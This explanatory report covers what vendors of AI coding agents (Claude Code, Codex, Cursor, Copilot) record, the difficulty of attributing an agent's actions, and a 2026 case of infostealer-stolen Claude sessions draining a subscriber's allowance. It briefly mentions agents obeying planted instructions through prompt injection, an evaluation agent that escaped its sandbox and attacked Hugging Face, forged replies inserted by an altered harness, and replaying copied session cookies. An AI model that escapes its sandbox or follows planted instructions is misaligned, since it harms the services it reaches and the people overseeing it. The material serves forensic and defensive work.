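# What vendors of AI coding tools log, and what they disclose about security

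## Coding agents, their records and the ways to report a compromise

An AI coding agent is a program that writes and changes software by repeatedly calling a language model and acting on its output. The main products are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and Cursor, a code editor that SpaceX owns and had renamed Grok Build by early December 2026. Earlier coding assistants mostly suggested text for a developer to accept. Agents open and edit files, start programs and send data over the network with the developer's own permissions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command the developer can.

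When a file disappears or an account runs up strange charges, the evidence of who or what did it is split among the user, the vendor, often an employer, and whichever outside service the agent used. The vendor usually holds a part that nobody else can reach, and it decides how much to tell the others. How well it can explain what happened depends on what the software recorded at the time.

### One request, step by step

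Engineers call the software around the model the *harness*. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses for *Harness Engineering*, which defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything in the agent except the model. The model on its own can only return text. The harness supplies the tools, assembles the text that the model receives, determines which actions need permission, and keeps the transcript.

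When a developer types "fix the failing tests", the harness sends the vendor much more than those four words. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), Codex first adds definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach), the rules for asking permission, any standing instructions, and a note of the current folder. The vendor's server runs the model on all of this. The harness also keeps a local copy. Claude Code, for example, writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the developer's home folder. This file is called a *session trace*, where a *session* is one continuous run of the agent for one signed-in account.

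The model returns either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request such as "run the test suite in this folder". Before anything happens on the developer's machine, the harness checks the request against its permissions. In Claude Code's Manual mode, it shows the developer an *approval prompt* before it edits a file or runs most commands. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky, so most commands run without a person having seen them first. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode unless someone changes the setting. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex combines fixed policy rules, a model that reviews approvals, and a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Users can also attach *hooks*, their own commands that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop. A hook before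 a tool call can allow or block the call, and *YUL* (2026) stresses that it runs regardless of the model's judgment. This also makes it a natural place to write a log line.

If the check passes, the harness runs the command. The operating system treats it like any other process the developer started. If the command pushes code to GitHub or queries a cloud database, the service receives a request with the developer's credential. The sandbox may not cover every tool. In Codex, it applies to the built-in shell tool, while tools from MCP servers (programs that offer an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol) have to enforce their own limits.

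The harness then appends the command's output to the earlier text, sends everything back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the model returns a message with no tool call. Codex resends the whole conversation each time, or a compacted version once it grows too long. So the vendor receives the contents of files the agent opened, along with the developer's words. It does not receive a record of what a command did, only the command and its output. If a command deletes a folder and prints nothing, the vendor's copy contains the command and an empty result.

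| Point in the loop | What a record can hold | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The user types a request | The message, with time, account and session | User's machine; vendor |
| The model proposes a tool call | Tool name and arguments | Vendor; user's machine |
| The harness checks permission | The decision, and whether a person, a rule or a classifier made it | User's machine; an employer that collects telemetry |
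| The command runs | Changed files and processes; requests to outside services | User's machine; third-party service |
| The result returns | The command's output | User's machine; vendor |

The local trace is the fullest of these records and the easiest to alter, because it is a plain text file that anyone with the developer's permissions, including the agent, can edit. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) compares disk images of a machine taken before and after each action of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, and rates the session transcript as the richest single source of evidence. It also notes that a tool call that appears in the program's runtime log but not in the transcript can indicate tampering. This check works only where a second record exists.

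Vendors keep their copies of records for a limited time. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a standard limit of 30 days for API customers' inputs and outputs, with exceptions for law, policy enforcement and special agreements. For organisations that retrieve records through its Compliance API, Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets a default of six years for transcripts of sessions on users' own machines. Three months after an incident, Anthropic may therefore still have one customer's records but not another's.

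An employer has only the records it chose to collect. Claude Code can export *telemetry*, event data that a tool sends to a server while it runs, to a collector the employer controls. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes a tracing feature that links each prompt to the tool calls it triggered and times the wait for permission separately from the execution. Tracing is off by default, and even when an administrator turns it on, it omits the text of prompts and tool inputs unless further settings include them. The records can also have unintended gaps. One user reported on GitHub that Claude Code, when it runs without an interactive screen, sends the event for a tool's result but never the event for the permission decision. If so, an employer could see that a command ran but not how it got permission.

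Outside services may also have evidence of what an agent did, but it can be hard to connect to the evidence held by the agent's operator. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations, where an agent had escaped its sandbox. Nothing in the attack traffic identified OpenAI, and the attack was attributed only when the two investigations were connected.

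### What "who did it" can mean

*Attribution* ties an action to a particular account, device and session, and to the person or agent that chose it. Establishing one of these may not establish the others. For example, a repository log may show that a developer's account deleted a branch at two in the morning. The developer may have typed the command, or asked an agent to tidy the repository without expecting it to delete the branch. The agent may have read a file with a planted instruction and obeyed it, which is *prompt injection*. Or an intruder may have used an *infostealer*, malware that collects saved passwords and login cookies, to copy the developer's session key or OAuth token. These credentials let a browser or program act for an account without a new login.

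The repository log alone is not enough to tell whether a developer or an agent acted, or whose instructions the agent followed. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent acts under a person's credential, its action looks exactly like that person's in every later log. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a credential with separate identifiers for the person and the agent, so that the receiving service can log both. This would distinguish the developer's own commands from the agent's, but it would not show whether the agent was following the developer or a planted instruction.

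A device identifier or network address can help show that an intruder used a stolen token, provided that the service recorded it and the intruder worked from another machine. The session trace can help show whether the agent deleted the branch. If it did, the trace should contain a tool call at a matching time. Resuming a session in Claude Code keeps its identifier, but forking it copies the history into a new session with its own identifier, so a prompt typed once can appear in two sessions. Where Claude works in a shared channel under an organisation's common identity, Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to find out who made a request.

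Determining who chose an action is the hardest part. Gruber and Hilgert grade each action as directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. A line marked "user" in a trace was not necessarily typed by a human. When OpenClaw's agent hands a task to a subagent, the subagent's transcript records that instruction under the role "user", and Codex inserts its own note about the working folder under the same role. Running the request again does not settle who chose the action either, because Gruber and Hilgert got different traces from identical actions under conditions as fixed as they could make them.

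Logs lose more information as delegation chains grow longer. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which then calls an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not where the task came from. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) use the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry a valid credential but that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Cryptographic signatures close part of the gap because they can prove that the holder of a key authorised something. But Surapani and colleagues argue that cryptography cannot prove that a person understood and wanted the particular result, since a model's unpredictable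 reasoning lies between the request and the command.

The information an investigator needs also depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Security work commonly attributes a tool call to either the user's intent or untrusted content. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) argues that a single attribution per action is too coarse, because the policy that permitted a command and the origin of one of its arguments can trace back to different parts of the record. A vendor that answers "your account did this" may be right but leave out what the customer wanted to know, such as where an argument came from.

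### Three places to take a report

A user who suspects a compromise can write to customer support, post on a public bug tracker or forum, or contact the vendor's security team.

Customer support handles one account at a time and typically deals with charges, refunds and lost logins, so it is the obvious place for someone to report unexplained use of their account. Because its answers are private, customers with the same symptom may never learn of one another.

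A public tracker works well for faults that other people can reproduce. The report about the missing permission event, for example, lists steps to follow, expected behaviour and actual behaviour, so strangers can confirm or correct it. Attackers can also read it, and a user who posts a session trace as evidence may publish passwords or private code with it.

The security route is for flaws in the product. On its security page for Claude Code, Anthropic asks people who find a vulnerability to keep it private and report it through the company's programme on HackerOne, a platform that runs reporting programmes for vendors. Anthropic also asks them to include detailed reproduction steps and allow time for a fix. Many vendors pay for valid reports, and these payments are known as bug bounties. For "suspicious behavior", Anthropic directs users on the same page to the `/feedback` command inside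 the tool.

None of these routes suits someone who has only noticed their account behaving oddly. Without reproduction steps, a vulnerability programme has little to investigate, and support may lack the means to examine session records. Anthropic's page also makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. That is fair when the approval prompt is accurate, but it gives a vendor grounds to blame a harmful command on user error.

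*Coordinated disclosure* is the practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. The vendor first decides whether the report falls within its *threat model*, its statement of which attacks the product should withstand. If it does, the vendor fixes the flaw and issues a *security advisory*, a public notice of the affected versions, the severity and the remedy. The flaw may also receive a CVE, a public identification number. An entry in the GitHub Advisory Database (2025) describes a high-severity flaw in Claude Code that an attacker could exploit by getting untrusted content into the model's context. A researcher reported it through HackerOne, and Anthropic shipped the fix by automatic update and forced older versions to upgrade. Anthropic published the advisory on 15 August 2025, once users were protected, which is the purpose of the delay. The US National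 Vulnerability Database listed the flaw the next day, and GitHub's own database followed on 18 August. Chocron and colleagues report that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that NIST, the US standards institute that adds analysis to the entries, now has to choose which ones to treat first.

An advisory describes a defect in a software version. It need not include whether anyone exploited the defect. An intrusion into a vendor's own servers may not involve any version that customers could update.

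### What obliges a vendor to speak, and to whom

Legal duties come from statutes and regulators, and some carry deadlines. The EU's AI Act requires automatic event logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Surapani and colleagues caution that this class depends on intended purpose and is narrower than many people assume. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies where personal data is involved, whatever the tool's risk class.

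A vendor's contractual duties can differ between customers of the same product. Anthropic's Commercial Terms cover Team, Enterprise and API users, while its Consumer Terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans. A company may have negotiated retention terms or a right to be notified that an individual subscriber lacks. A third party whose server an agent damaged generally has no contract with the vendor.

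Professional duties are what competent people in the field expect of one another, with reputation as the main sanction. One is coordinated disclosure, which binds researchers as well as vendors. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, want every action an agent takes to be traceable to that agent, the person it acted for and the permission it had. They ask developers to log tool calls, parameters, outputs and reasoning, and to let users inspect what an agent did for them. They ask deployers to protect those logs against tampering. None of these duties is enforceable by itself, but a statute or contract can adopt them.

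Any of these duties may be owed to affected customers, the public, or both. An affected customer needs to know which sessions or files an intruder reached, over what period, and which credentials to revoke. Publishing much of this would harm the customer. The public, which includes other vendors, researchers and people deciding whether to buy the tool, needs to know that the incident happened, how it worked and what has changed. A vendor with poor logs can still publish a general description, but to notify the right customers it has to link the intruder's actions to their accounts. If it can't, it has to either warn customers who were never at risk or leave out some who were.

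## A Claude subscriber's usage rose while the account was idle (August 2026)

On 4 August 2026 Grant De Swardt, an independent AI consultant in East Sussex, England, noticed that the usage meter on his Claude account was rising although he had done no work with it. He paid $200 a month for Claude Max 20x, an individual plan whose meter shows the percentage of his allowance used. Infobae's *Hackers ponen en la mira a suscriptores de Claude* (2026) gives a full account of what followed. The rise continued the next day, so De Swardt switched off everything he had connected to Claude, including scheduled tasks, cloud runs and local processes. The meter still went from 45% to 55%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026).

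His test made it unlikely that his own running programs were responsible, but it could not distinguish between someone else using the account, a job he had overlooked on a remote server, and a faulty meter. The session traces in his home folder would not have helped much, because a stranger's sessions would be recorded on the stranger's computer. Only Anthropic could see every request that counted against his allowance.

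De Swardt asked Anthropic for an itemised breakdown of his token use. Anthropic did not provide one, but it acknowledged irregular activity. It suspended his paid account, invalidated his sessions and Claude Code tokens, and refunded £44.49 (about $60) for the unused part of his subscription. It told him that someone had used a compromised session key to create unauthorised OAuth tokens for Claude Code. Webtekno's *Claude Tokenleriniz Tehlikede* adds that Anthropic had found an outside service using the account to run other people's work.

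Anthropic restored the account after about two weeks, but De Swardt cancelled his subscription. He runs a one-person business and had used AI agents for administration and coding, so the suspension stopped much of his work. He found no sign of malware on his computer and still does not know how anyone obtained his session key.

### Anthropic's emails about infostealers

After De Swardt posted about the problem on Reddit, he learned that others had it too. One subscriber there reported reaching 49% of a limit in about 12 minutes, and others said they had hit their maximum on days when they had not used Claude. These reports are unverified, but in the last week of August Anthropic began emailing subscribers about a campaign of session theft.

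*Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) lists the six malware families that Anthropic named: Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* gives a longer text of the email. Anthropic wrote that a "bad actor" was taking Claude sessions from data that infostealers had collected and using them to consume subscribers' allowances. It told recipients that this was the likely cause if their limits had seemed to refill and then drain while they were away.

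Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. According to Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026), subscribers can buy "usage credits" to continue past their limit at API prices, and can turn on automatic purchases for when the balance runs low. An intruder on such an account could use up the credits and, while a card was saved, trigger further purchases.

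In the emails, Anthropic wrote that it had "no reason to believe" the malware was related to Claude or to anything the recipient had done with it. It described the recipient's computer as "likely" infected and its own investigation as ongoing. The explanation fits well for at least one recipient, a Reddit user who shared the email, traced the infection to a pirated game and said that Windows Defender had missed it. Because scans can miss malware, De Swardt's failure to find any is weak evidence that he never had it. But the Reddit case does not show that he did, and Anthropic has published nothing that links his session key to a particular infection.

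The claim that the malware is unrelated to Claude is also narrower than it may sound, because criminals have used Claude's name to spread infostealers. *Session Hijacked, Bank Account Drained*, the blogger cyborghound's account of an April 2026 theft, cites Malwarebytes' documentation of fake Claude Code installation pages that delivered an infostealer called Amatera. Amatera is not among the six families in Anthropic's email. Malware from such a page would not come from Anthropic's software, but people would get it because they wanted to use that software.

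### How a copied cookie gets past two-factor authentication

Two-factor authentication protects the login. Claude users log in through Google or a link sent to their email address, so any second factor belongs to the Google or email account. After login, Claude's website gives the browser a session cookie containing a secret session key. The browser sends the cookie with every later request, and the server treats whoever presents it as the logged-in user, without requiring the second factor again until the session ends.

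A thief who has copied the session cookie with an infostealer can load it into another browser and get into the account without a password or code, a technique called *replay*. Anthropic says in *How do I log out of all active sessions?* that a session lasts 28 days and that any activity on the site renews it for another 28, so a session in regular use may never expire.

De Swardt's intruder also authorized a copy of Claude Code. To use Claude Code with a subscription, a person approves the program from a logged-in browser, and Anthropic then issues OAuth tokens to that copy. Anyone holding a live session can approve a copy on their own machine in the same way. That copy gets its own access token, which it sends with its requests, and a refresh token, which it uses to obtain new access tokens. The thief can then work through Claude Code without the browser cookie, while Anthropic charges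 the usage to the subscriber.

*Inside the underground market for AI access*, by the login-security company Okta, describes sellers offering AI services at 70% to 90% below normal subscription prices, some of them through hijacked accounts. In a separate analysis, Okta examined a batch of infostealer data released free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026, two days before De Swardt noticed his usage meter. The batch covered 5,871 infected machines, and Okta found 561 different Anthropic session tokens on 404 of them. Of these tokens, 164 had not yet expired, but Okta did not report trying to use them, so some may already have been invalid. Nothing connects this batch to De Swardt, but such tokens were common in a dataset that Okta calls relatively small.

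One remedy is to tie each session to a device. With *Device Bound Session Credentials*, the browser must prove that it is running on the machine where the user logged in, so a copied cookie does not work elsewhere. Chrome for Windows has supported this since March 2026, but each website must also adopt it.

### What logging out cancels

Claude has a button for signing out of all devices, which according to Anthropic's help page covers web browsers, mobile devices and desktop applications. According to the same page, users should remove Claude Code tokens one at a time on a different settings screen. A subscriber who suspects theft and uses only the sign-out button could leave an intruder's Claude Code token working.

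The blogger cyborghound believes this happened in April 2026. On 17 April someone used the blogger's account to buy three gift subscriptions within two minutes, for a total of $341.12. The blogger signed out all Claude sessions that night, then found issue 43801 on Claude Code's public tracker, whose reporter said that issued tokens still worked three to four days after "Log out all sessions". cyborghound calls this a confirmed bug and concludes that the thief's token remained valid throughout.

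The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The post describes no use of the account after the sign-out, and the blogger admits not knowing how the thief got in. The Mac's system logs recorded the lid and display, and they show convincingly that the laptop was closed during the purchases. The post also describes a Windows session in the blogger's Google account, although the blogger owns no Windows machine. An intruder in that account could have used it to log in to Claude without a Claude Code token. The post recommends cancelling tokens by removing Claude Code from the Google account's list of connected apps. This advice is doubtful too, because that list controls access to Google, and Anthropic issues the Claude Code tokens.

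It is unclear whether Anthropic has since changed the button. It can revoke the tokens from its own side, as it did for De Swardt in August. Its help page still treats the two kinds of login separately, without stating that the general button covers both. *Claude for Chrome Still Logged In After Logout*, an undated guide from Aident AI, which sells its own integration tools, describes similar reports that Anthropic's browser extension stays signed in after an account-wide logout and may appear on neither list. Aident AI cites an open GitHub issue and acknowledges that the reports do not show the extension caused anyone's unexplained usage.

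The safe course for a subscriber is to use both controls and ask Anthropic to revoke anything those controls don't cover. Anthropic told the people it emailed to remove the malware first, because an infected computer can leak the next session too.

### Four explanations for the same ten points

Usage can rise on an idle account for at least four reasons. The meter may be wrong, a forgotten task may still be running, a thief may be using a stolen session, or several people may be using a shared or resold account. A metering fault was a reasonable guess in August. MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026) describes a wave of complaints, beginning on 23 March, from subscribers who said they had used up their five-hour allowances within one or two hours on workloads that had caused no trouble before. Excélsior's *Hackers roban tokens de Claude y usan cuentas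 sin permiso; así operan* mentions another user with a case like De Swardt's who at first reported it on GitHub as a possible service error.

A list with one line per request would distinguish most of these cases if each line gave the time, the credential that authorised the request, the client program, the network address, the model, and the number of tokens (units of text) the model processed. The table gives the pattern to expect from each cause.

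| Field | Meter fault | Forgotten task | Stolen session | Shared or resold account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No requests, or too few | Regular intervals | Any hour, even while the owner works | Many requests overlapping, day and night |
| OAuth token | None, or the owner's usual one | One the owner set up earlier | One created when the owner was not logging in | One token behind many people's work |
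| Client | None, or the usual one | A scheduler, script or cloud run | Often Claude Code on an unknown machine | A reseller's software, perhaps posing as Claude Code |
| Network address | None, or the owner's | A home, office or rented server | Unfamiliar, unless disguised | A data centre, or many addresses |
| Model | No pattern | The one set for the task | The thief's choice | A mixture |
| Tokens used | Total does not match the meter | Similar in each run | Uneven, often large | Many unrelated sizes |

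Suppose De Swardt's full allowance were 1,000 units. A rise from 45% to 55% would then be 100 units, so the first check is whether the requests listed for that interval add up to 100. If they add up to only 10, or if there are none, the meter is at fault. It is also at fault if one request appears twice with the same time and size. Only the time and size fields can show whether the meter is at fault, because a stolen session and a forgotten task both produce real requests.

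Suppose instead that the list adds up to 100. Twenty-five requests at five-minute intervals, each using 4 units and all under a token he created in June, would suggest an automatic job. The client and address would help him find the machine it runs on. Three long bursts of Claude Code under a token created on 3 August, when he had not logged in anywhere, would suggest theft. Dozens of overlapping requests to different models under that token would suggest that a service was passing its customers' work through his account, which is what Webtekno says Anthropic found.

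Of these fields, the model is the weakest clue, since anyone can choose any model. A thief can also falsify the client's name. Network addresses can mislead too. Okta describes browsers built for stolen sessions that route traffic through a proxy, so that a login seems to come from a plausible place. The OAuth token is the strongest clue, because Anthropic issues it and can record when it did so and which session approved it. The token's origin belongs in the record as a seventh field. Anthropic relied on it when it told De Swardt that a compromised session key had created the unauthorised tokens.

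The finding that an outside service was running other people's work does not, by itself, establish how that service got in, and even a complete record would leave the question open. A thief might have sold a stolen session to a reseller. Or the account holder might have connected the account to an outside service, perhaps for a legitimate purpose, and the service might have used it for other customers. Either way, a valid session would approve a new token, and requests would reach Anthropic's servers from machines the subscriber doesn't own. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to learn from the subscriber which services had access, or find evidence on the subscriber's computer. Nothing in the reports suggests that De Swardt had linked his account to such a service.

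### The case for itemised usage

Anthropic already has much of the information that such a list requires. To charge usage to an account, it has to work out which account each request belongs to and how much the request costs. In De Swardt's case it also traced the activity to particular tokens and to the session that created them. With those details during the intrusion, he could have recognised or ruled out his own programs and revoked the right token. Instead he stopped his tools one by one and watched his usage percentage.

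A vendor has reasons to withhold some of this. A list of network addresses would reveal the subscriber's whereabouts to anyone who broke into the account. An agent can make hundreds of requests in an afternoon, too many for most people to read. Detailed records might also help thieves learn which patterns attract attention. These are good reasons to show approximate locations and to group requests by token and hour, but much weaker reasons to show only a total. The list would not need to include prompts, so it would not expose what the reseller's customers had asked. Business customers can already collect far more detailed logs of their own developers' use.

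Subscribers already had a list of their logins before De Swardt's trouble began. Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions*, dated March 2026, describes a settings page that shows each session's browser and operating system, approximate location and last update. Users can end any session they don't recognise. The page has no usage figures, so a subscriber who finds an unfamiliar session can't tell whether it is using up the allowance. Claude Code's tokens are on a separate screen. The list Anthropic documents for Claude for Government also shows the type of application and how the user signed in. OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* describes entries that can name the application, such as Codex, with the sign-in time and approximate location.

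None of these lists shows what each login has used. De Swardt complained that subscribers could see their total usage but not the activity behind it, and Infobae still described the complaint as unresolved in mid-September 2026. DonanımHaber's *Hackerların Claude kullanıcılarından token çaldığı ortaya çıktı* makes the same point and warns that a theft could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

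A simpler measure is to email users whenever someone creates a new OAuth authorisation on their account. A user of OpenAI's forum requests this, along with a history of past authorisations, in *Add OAuth session management for OpenAI developer tools and Codex CLI*. Such an email from Anthropic could have alerted De Swardt to the unauthorised tokens when the intruder created them, before his meter had moved.

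## What Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot record

De Swardt's personal plan showed him only a percentage of his allowance. A company that buys the same kind of tool can collect much more, including the text of every command in some products. Most of that collection is off by default, and turning it on after an incident doesn't recover earlier events.

The records are files on the developer's machine, telemetry that the employer collects, or logs that the vendor keeps for a customer's administrators. The four products differ most in what their vendors offer administrators.

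### Files on the developer's machine

Anthropic warns that the operating system's file permissions are the only protection for Claude Code's session traces. If a command prints a password, the trace will contain that password.

By default, Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days. A user can shorten the period to one day, delete a project's traces with one command, or set a variable so that Claude Code never writes them. These controls protect privacy, but they also make evidence easy to remove. Since version 2.1.248, Claude Code keeps traces of sessions from the Claude desktop app indefinitely unless someone sets a limit. An investigator who arrives five weeks after an incident may therefore find the trace of a desktop session but not one from the terminal.

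Codex stores its local state in the `.codex` folder in the user's home directory. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, the folder's contents include logs, caches and, if history persistence is enabled, a history file.

How long Anthropic keeps its own copy of a session depends on the account. The standard period is 30 days for API customers and for Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. For Free, Pro and Max plans, it is five years if the user allows Anthropic to train on their data and 30 days if not. Anthropic also keeps transcripts for five years if users submit them through the `/feedback` command.

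Claude Code separately sends Anthropic operational data about speed, errors and usage patterns unless the user opts out. The data contains no code or file paths, so it would be little help in working out what an agent did to a project.

### Telemetry that an employer can collect

Claude Code and Codex can both export telemetry to an employer's collector, but neither does so by default. Both use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for event data, so one collector can receive events from both and pass them to the system the security team uses for alerts. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that Codex leaves export off so that local runs stay self-contained.

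According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code attaches identifiers to each event, including the session and, when the developer has signed in with a Claude account, the account, email address and organisation. All events that follow from one prompt also share a prompt identifier. Each tool call has its own identifier, and events for requests to the model include the request number that Anthropic's server returned. An investigator can use these identifiers to trace a command back to the prompt that led to it, or forward to the vendor's records.

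*Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex records a conversation identifier, the OpenAI account, the login method and the terminal type. *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an event at the start of each session that records the approval policy, the sandbox settings and the connected MCP servers. After an incident, investigators can use that event to see what the agent could do without asking anyone.

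The identifiers are weaker for companies that don't use Claude accounts. When a developer runs Claude Code with an API key, or through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, the only identifiers in each event are the session and a random installation number. Claude Code stores that number in a file in the home folder, and a developer who deletes the file gets a new, unrelated number. Anthropic advises these companies to add the employee's identity themselves.

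**What the events contain.** If Claude Code deletes a build folder with `rm -rf build` while telemetry is on and no other settings have been changed, the collector receives the name of the tool (Bash, which runs shell commands), the time, the duration, the size of the input in bytes and whether the tool succeeded, but not the command itself. An administrator has to turn on a setting for tool details to include the command, and separate settings to include the text of prompts and replies. Without the tool-details setting, Claude Code also replaces the names of tools from user-configured MCP servers with the generic label `mcp_tool`.

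Codex also leaves out prompt text by default, but its event for a completed tool call has fields for the command's arguments and output. An OpenAI pull request (a proposed code change), reproduced on letscooking.netlify.app, removes those details, along with email addresses, account identifiers and host names, from Codex's *traces*, which engineers use to study performance. It doesn't change the security logs. So a Codex customer who turns on event logs may unintentionally collect commands and any secrets in them, while a Claude Code customer may find after an incident that the commands are missing.

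**Approvals.** Codex and Claude Code both log permission decisions. Codex records whether a call was approved once, approved for the session, denied or aborted, and whether the answer came from the configuration or the user. Claude Code distinguishes more sources, with separate labels for a one-time "yes", a "yes, and don't ask again", a "no", a dismissed prompt and a decision by a hook.

Its label `config` is much less precise. It covers company policy, the user's own rules, the session's permission mode, tools that Anthropic considers inherently safe, and permissions that the user gave earlier in the session. Anthropic acknowledges that the event doesn't show which of these applied. If a developer chooses "don't ask again" on Monday, Claude Code logs the choice once and labels every matching command for the rest of the week `config`. Commands approved in auto mode, now the default for interactive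 sessions, would also get this label, because it covers the permission mode. Claude Code logs each change of permission mode as a separate event, but a session that stays in auto mode has no change to log.

Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged some failed permission requests as if the user had answered "no". An investigator could therefore conclude from such an event that someone had refused a command when nobody had seen it.

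A period without telemetry may mean that nothing happened or that the machine wasn't reporting. In April 2026, according to Vaughan, Codex sent no telemetry when another program used it as an MCP server. In Claude Code, an administrator can fix the destination of telemetry through managed settings, which developers can't override. But the exporter is a separate setting, and unless the administrator sets that too, a developer can switch a signal off. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could also redirect events away from the company's collector.

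### What the vendor keeps for administrators

Claude Enterprise customers can retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions from Anthropic. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) dates the feature's launch to 11 August 2026, and Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes it as a beta. The feature is part of the Compliance API, which Anthropic says the customer's Primary Owner, its most senior administrator, has to enable first. Sessions that ended before then are not included.

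According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, Anthropic builds the transcript on its own servers as requests arrive, so the developer's machine needs no extra software. The transcript includes prompts, replies, tool calls and the text of tool results, but not the model's reasoning, the system prompt or device information. Passwords in it are not masked. By default, each tool input and each text entry in a tool result is cut off at 10,000 bytes, although an administrator can request up to about a megabyte. Like any copy made on the vendor's side, the transcript shows an investigator a command and its output but not everything the command did.

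Unlike the file on the laptop, Anthropic's copy can expose forged model replies. The harness resends the conversation, including the model's earlier replies, with each request, so an altered harness could insert replies that the model never gave. Anthropic compares the resent replies with those it captured and marks any it can't match as `client_asserted`, meaning that their authorship is unverified. This check can't prove that the record is complete, a problem for researchers that a later section covers.

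The label "user" is no more reliable here than in a local trace. `CLAUDE.md`, a project file of standing instructions for Claude, appears as ordinary content under that role, so an instruction an attacker planted in the file would look like the developer's own.

Anthropic does not provide employers with transcripts of Claude Code sessions that use an API key from its developer console, run through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, run in Anthropic's cloud, or fall under an agreement not to retain data. The developer must also be signed in with the company's Enterprise account, so work under a personal Claude subscription on a company laptop leaves no transcript for the employer.

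Enterprise customers also have an older audit log, from which organisation owners can export the past 180 days. It records sign-ins, invitations, project changes and the creation of chats, with IP address, device identifier and browser details where available. It contains no chat text, and the listed events include no actions by Claude Code. Anthropic's *Compliance API* provides a similar activity feed, with the user's email and IP address, which developer-console customers can also get. Commands and device details are therefore in separate records, which an administrator has to match by user and time.

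*Cursor* gives administrators much less content. SenseOn, a security company that compared the logs of several AI tools using their documentation, confirms earlier reports that Cursor's audit log leaves out prompts, agent responses and generated code. The log covers logins, changes to users and roles, API keys being created or revoked, spending limits, repository settings and changes to privacy mode. Each entry can include the time, an event identifier, the team, the repository, an IP address and the user's email. Only Enterprise customers get the log, and they can stream it to their own security systems or storage. Cursor directs customers who want a more detailed record to build it with hooks, and advises them to log who acted, when and on which file rather than the content.

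SenseOn also found no log hosted by Anthropic for administrators of Claude Code. The session transcripts have overtaken that finding.

*OpenAI* has two logs that are easy to confuse. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers can retrieve workspace events from a compliance platform. SenseOn reports that the platform keeps these events for 30 days. Reading conversation content there requires a separate permission that only a workspace owner can grant. The other log, on OpenAI's developer platform, records changes to keys, users, projects and settings, but not prompts, replies or tool calls. A company that authenticates Codex with an API key and relies on this log could learn that someone created the key, but not what Codex did with it.

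*GitHub Copilot* has an audit log for organisations on its Business and Enterprise plans. According to GitHub's documentation, the log holds 180 days of events about licences, policies and agents' work on GitHub's site. It does not include prompts that developers type to Copilot on a local machine. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word and Teams, is a separate product with its own audit log.

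SenseOn's account also confirms the reported weakness in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol defines how a server can send log messages to the program that uses it, with severity levels and a rule against including passwords. But servers don't have to log tool calls, and the receiving program may discard any message. Two servers that perform the same action may therefore leave quite different records, or none.

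| Record | What it holds | Off or absent by default | Identifiers | Kept for | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code trace on the machine | Prompts, replies, commands, output | Nothing major | Session | 30 days by default | Any user |
| Claude Code telemetry | Tool names, timings, approvals, token counts | All of it; then prompts, replies and commands | Session, account, email, organisation | As long as the employer chooses | Anyone with a collector |
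| Claude Enterprise transcripts | Prompts, replies, tool calls and results | All of it; device details and reasoning are never included | Session, user, organisation | Six years by default | Enterprise |
| Claude audit log | Sign-ins, invitations, chat and project events | Prompts, code and commands | User, IP address, device | 180 days in the export | Enterprise |
| Codex telemetry | Tool calls, approvals, token counts | All of it; then prompt text | Conversation, account | As long as the employer chooses | Anyone with a collector |
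| ChatGPT compliance logs | Workspace events | Conversation text, without the owner's permission | User, workspace | 30 days | Enterprise, Edu |
| Cursor audit log | Logins, roles, keys, settings | Prompts, replies and code | Email, IP address, team, repository | Exportable to the customer's own storage | Enterprise |
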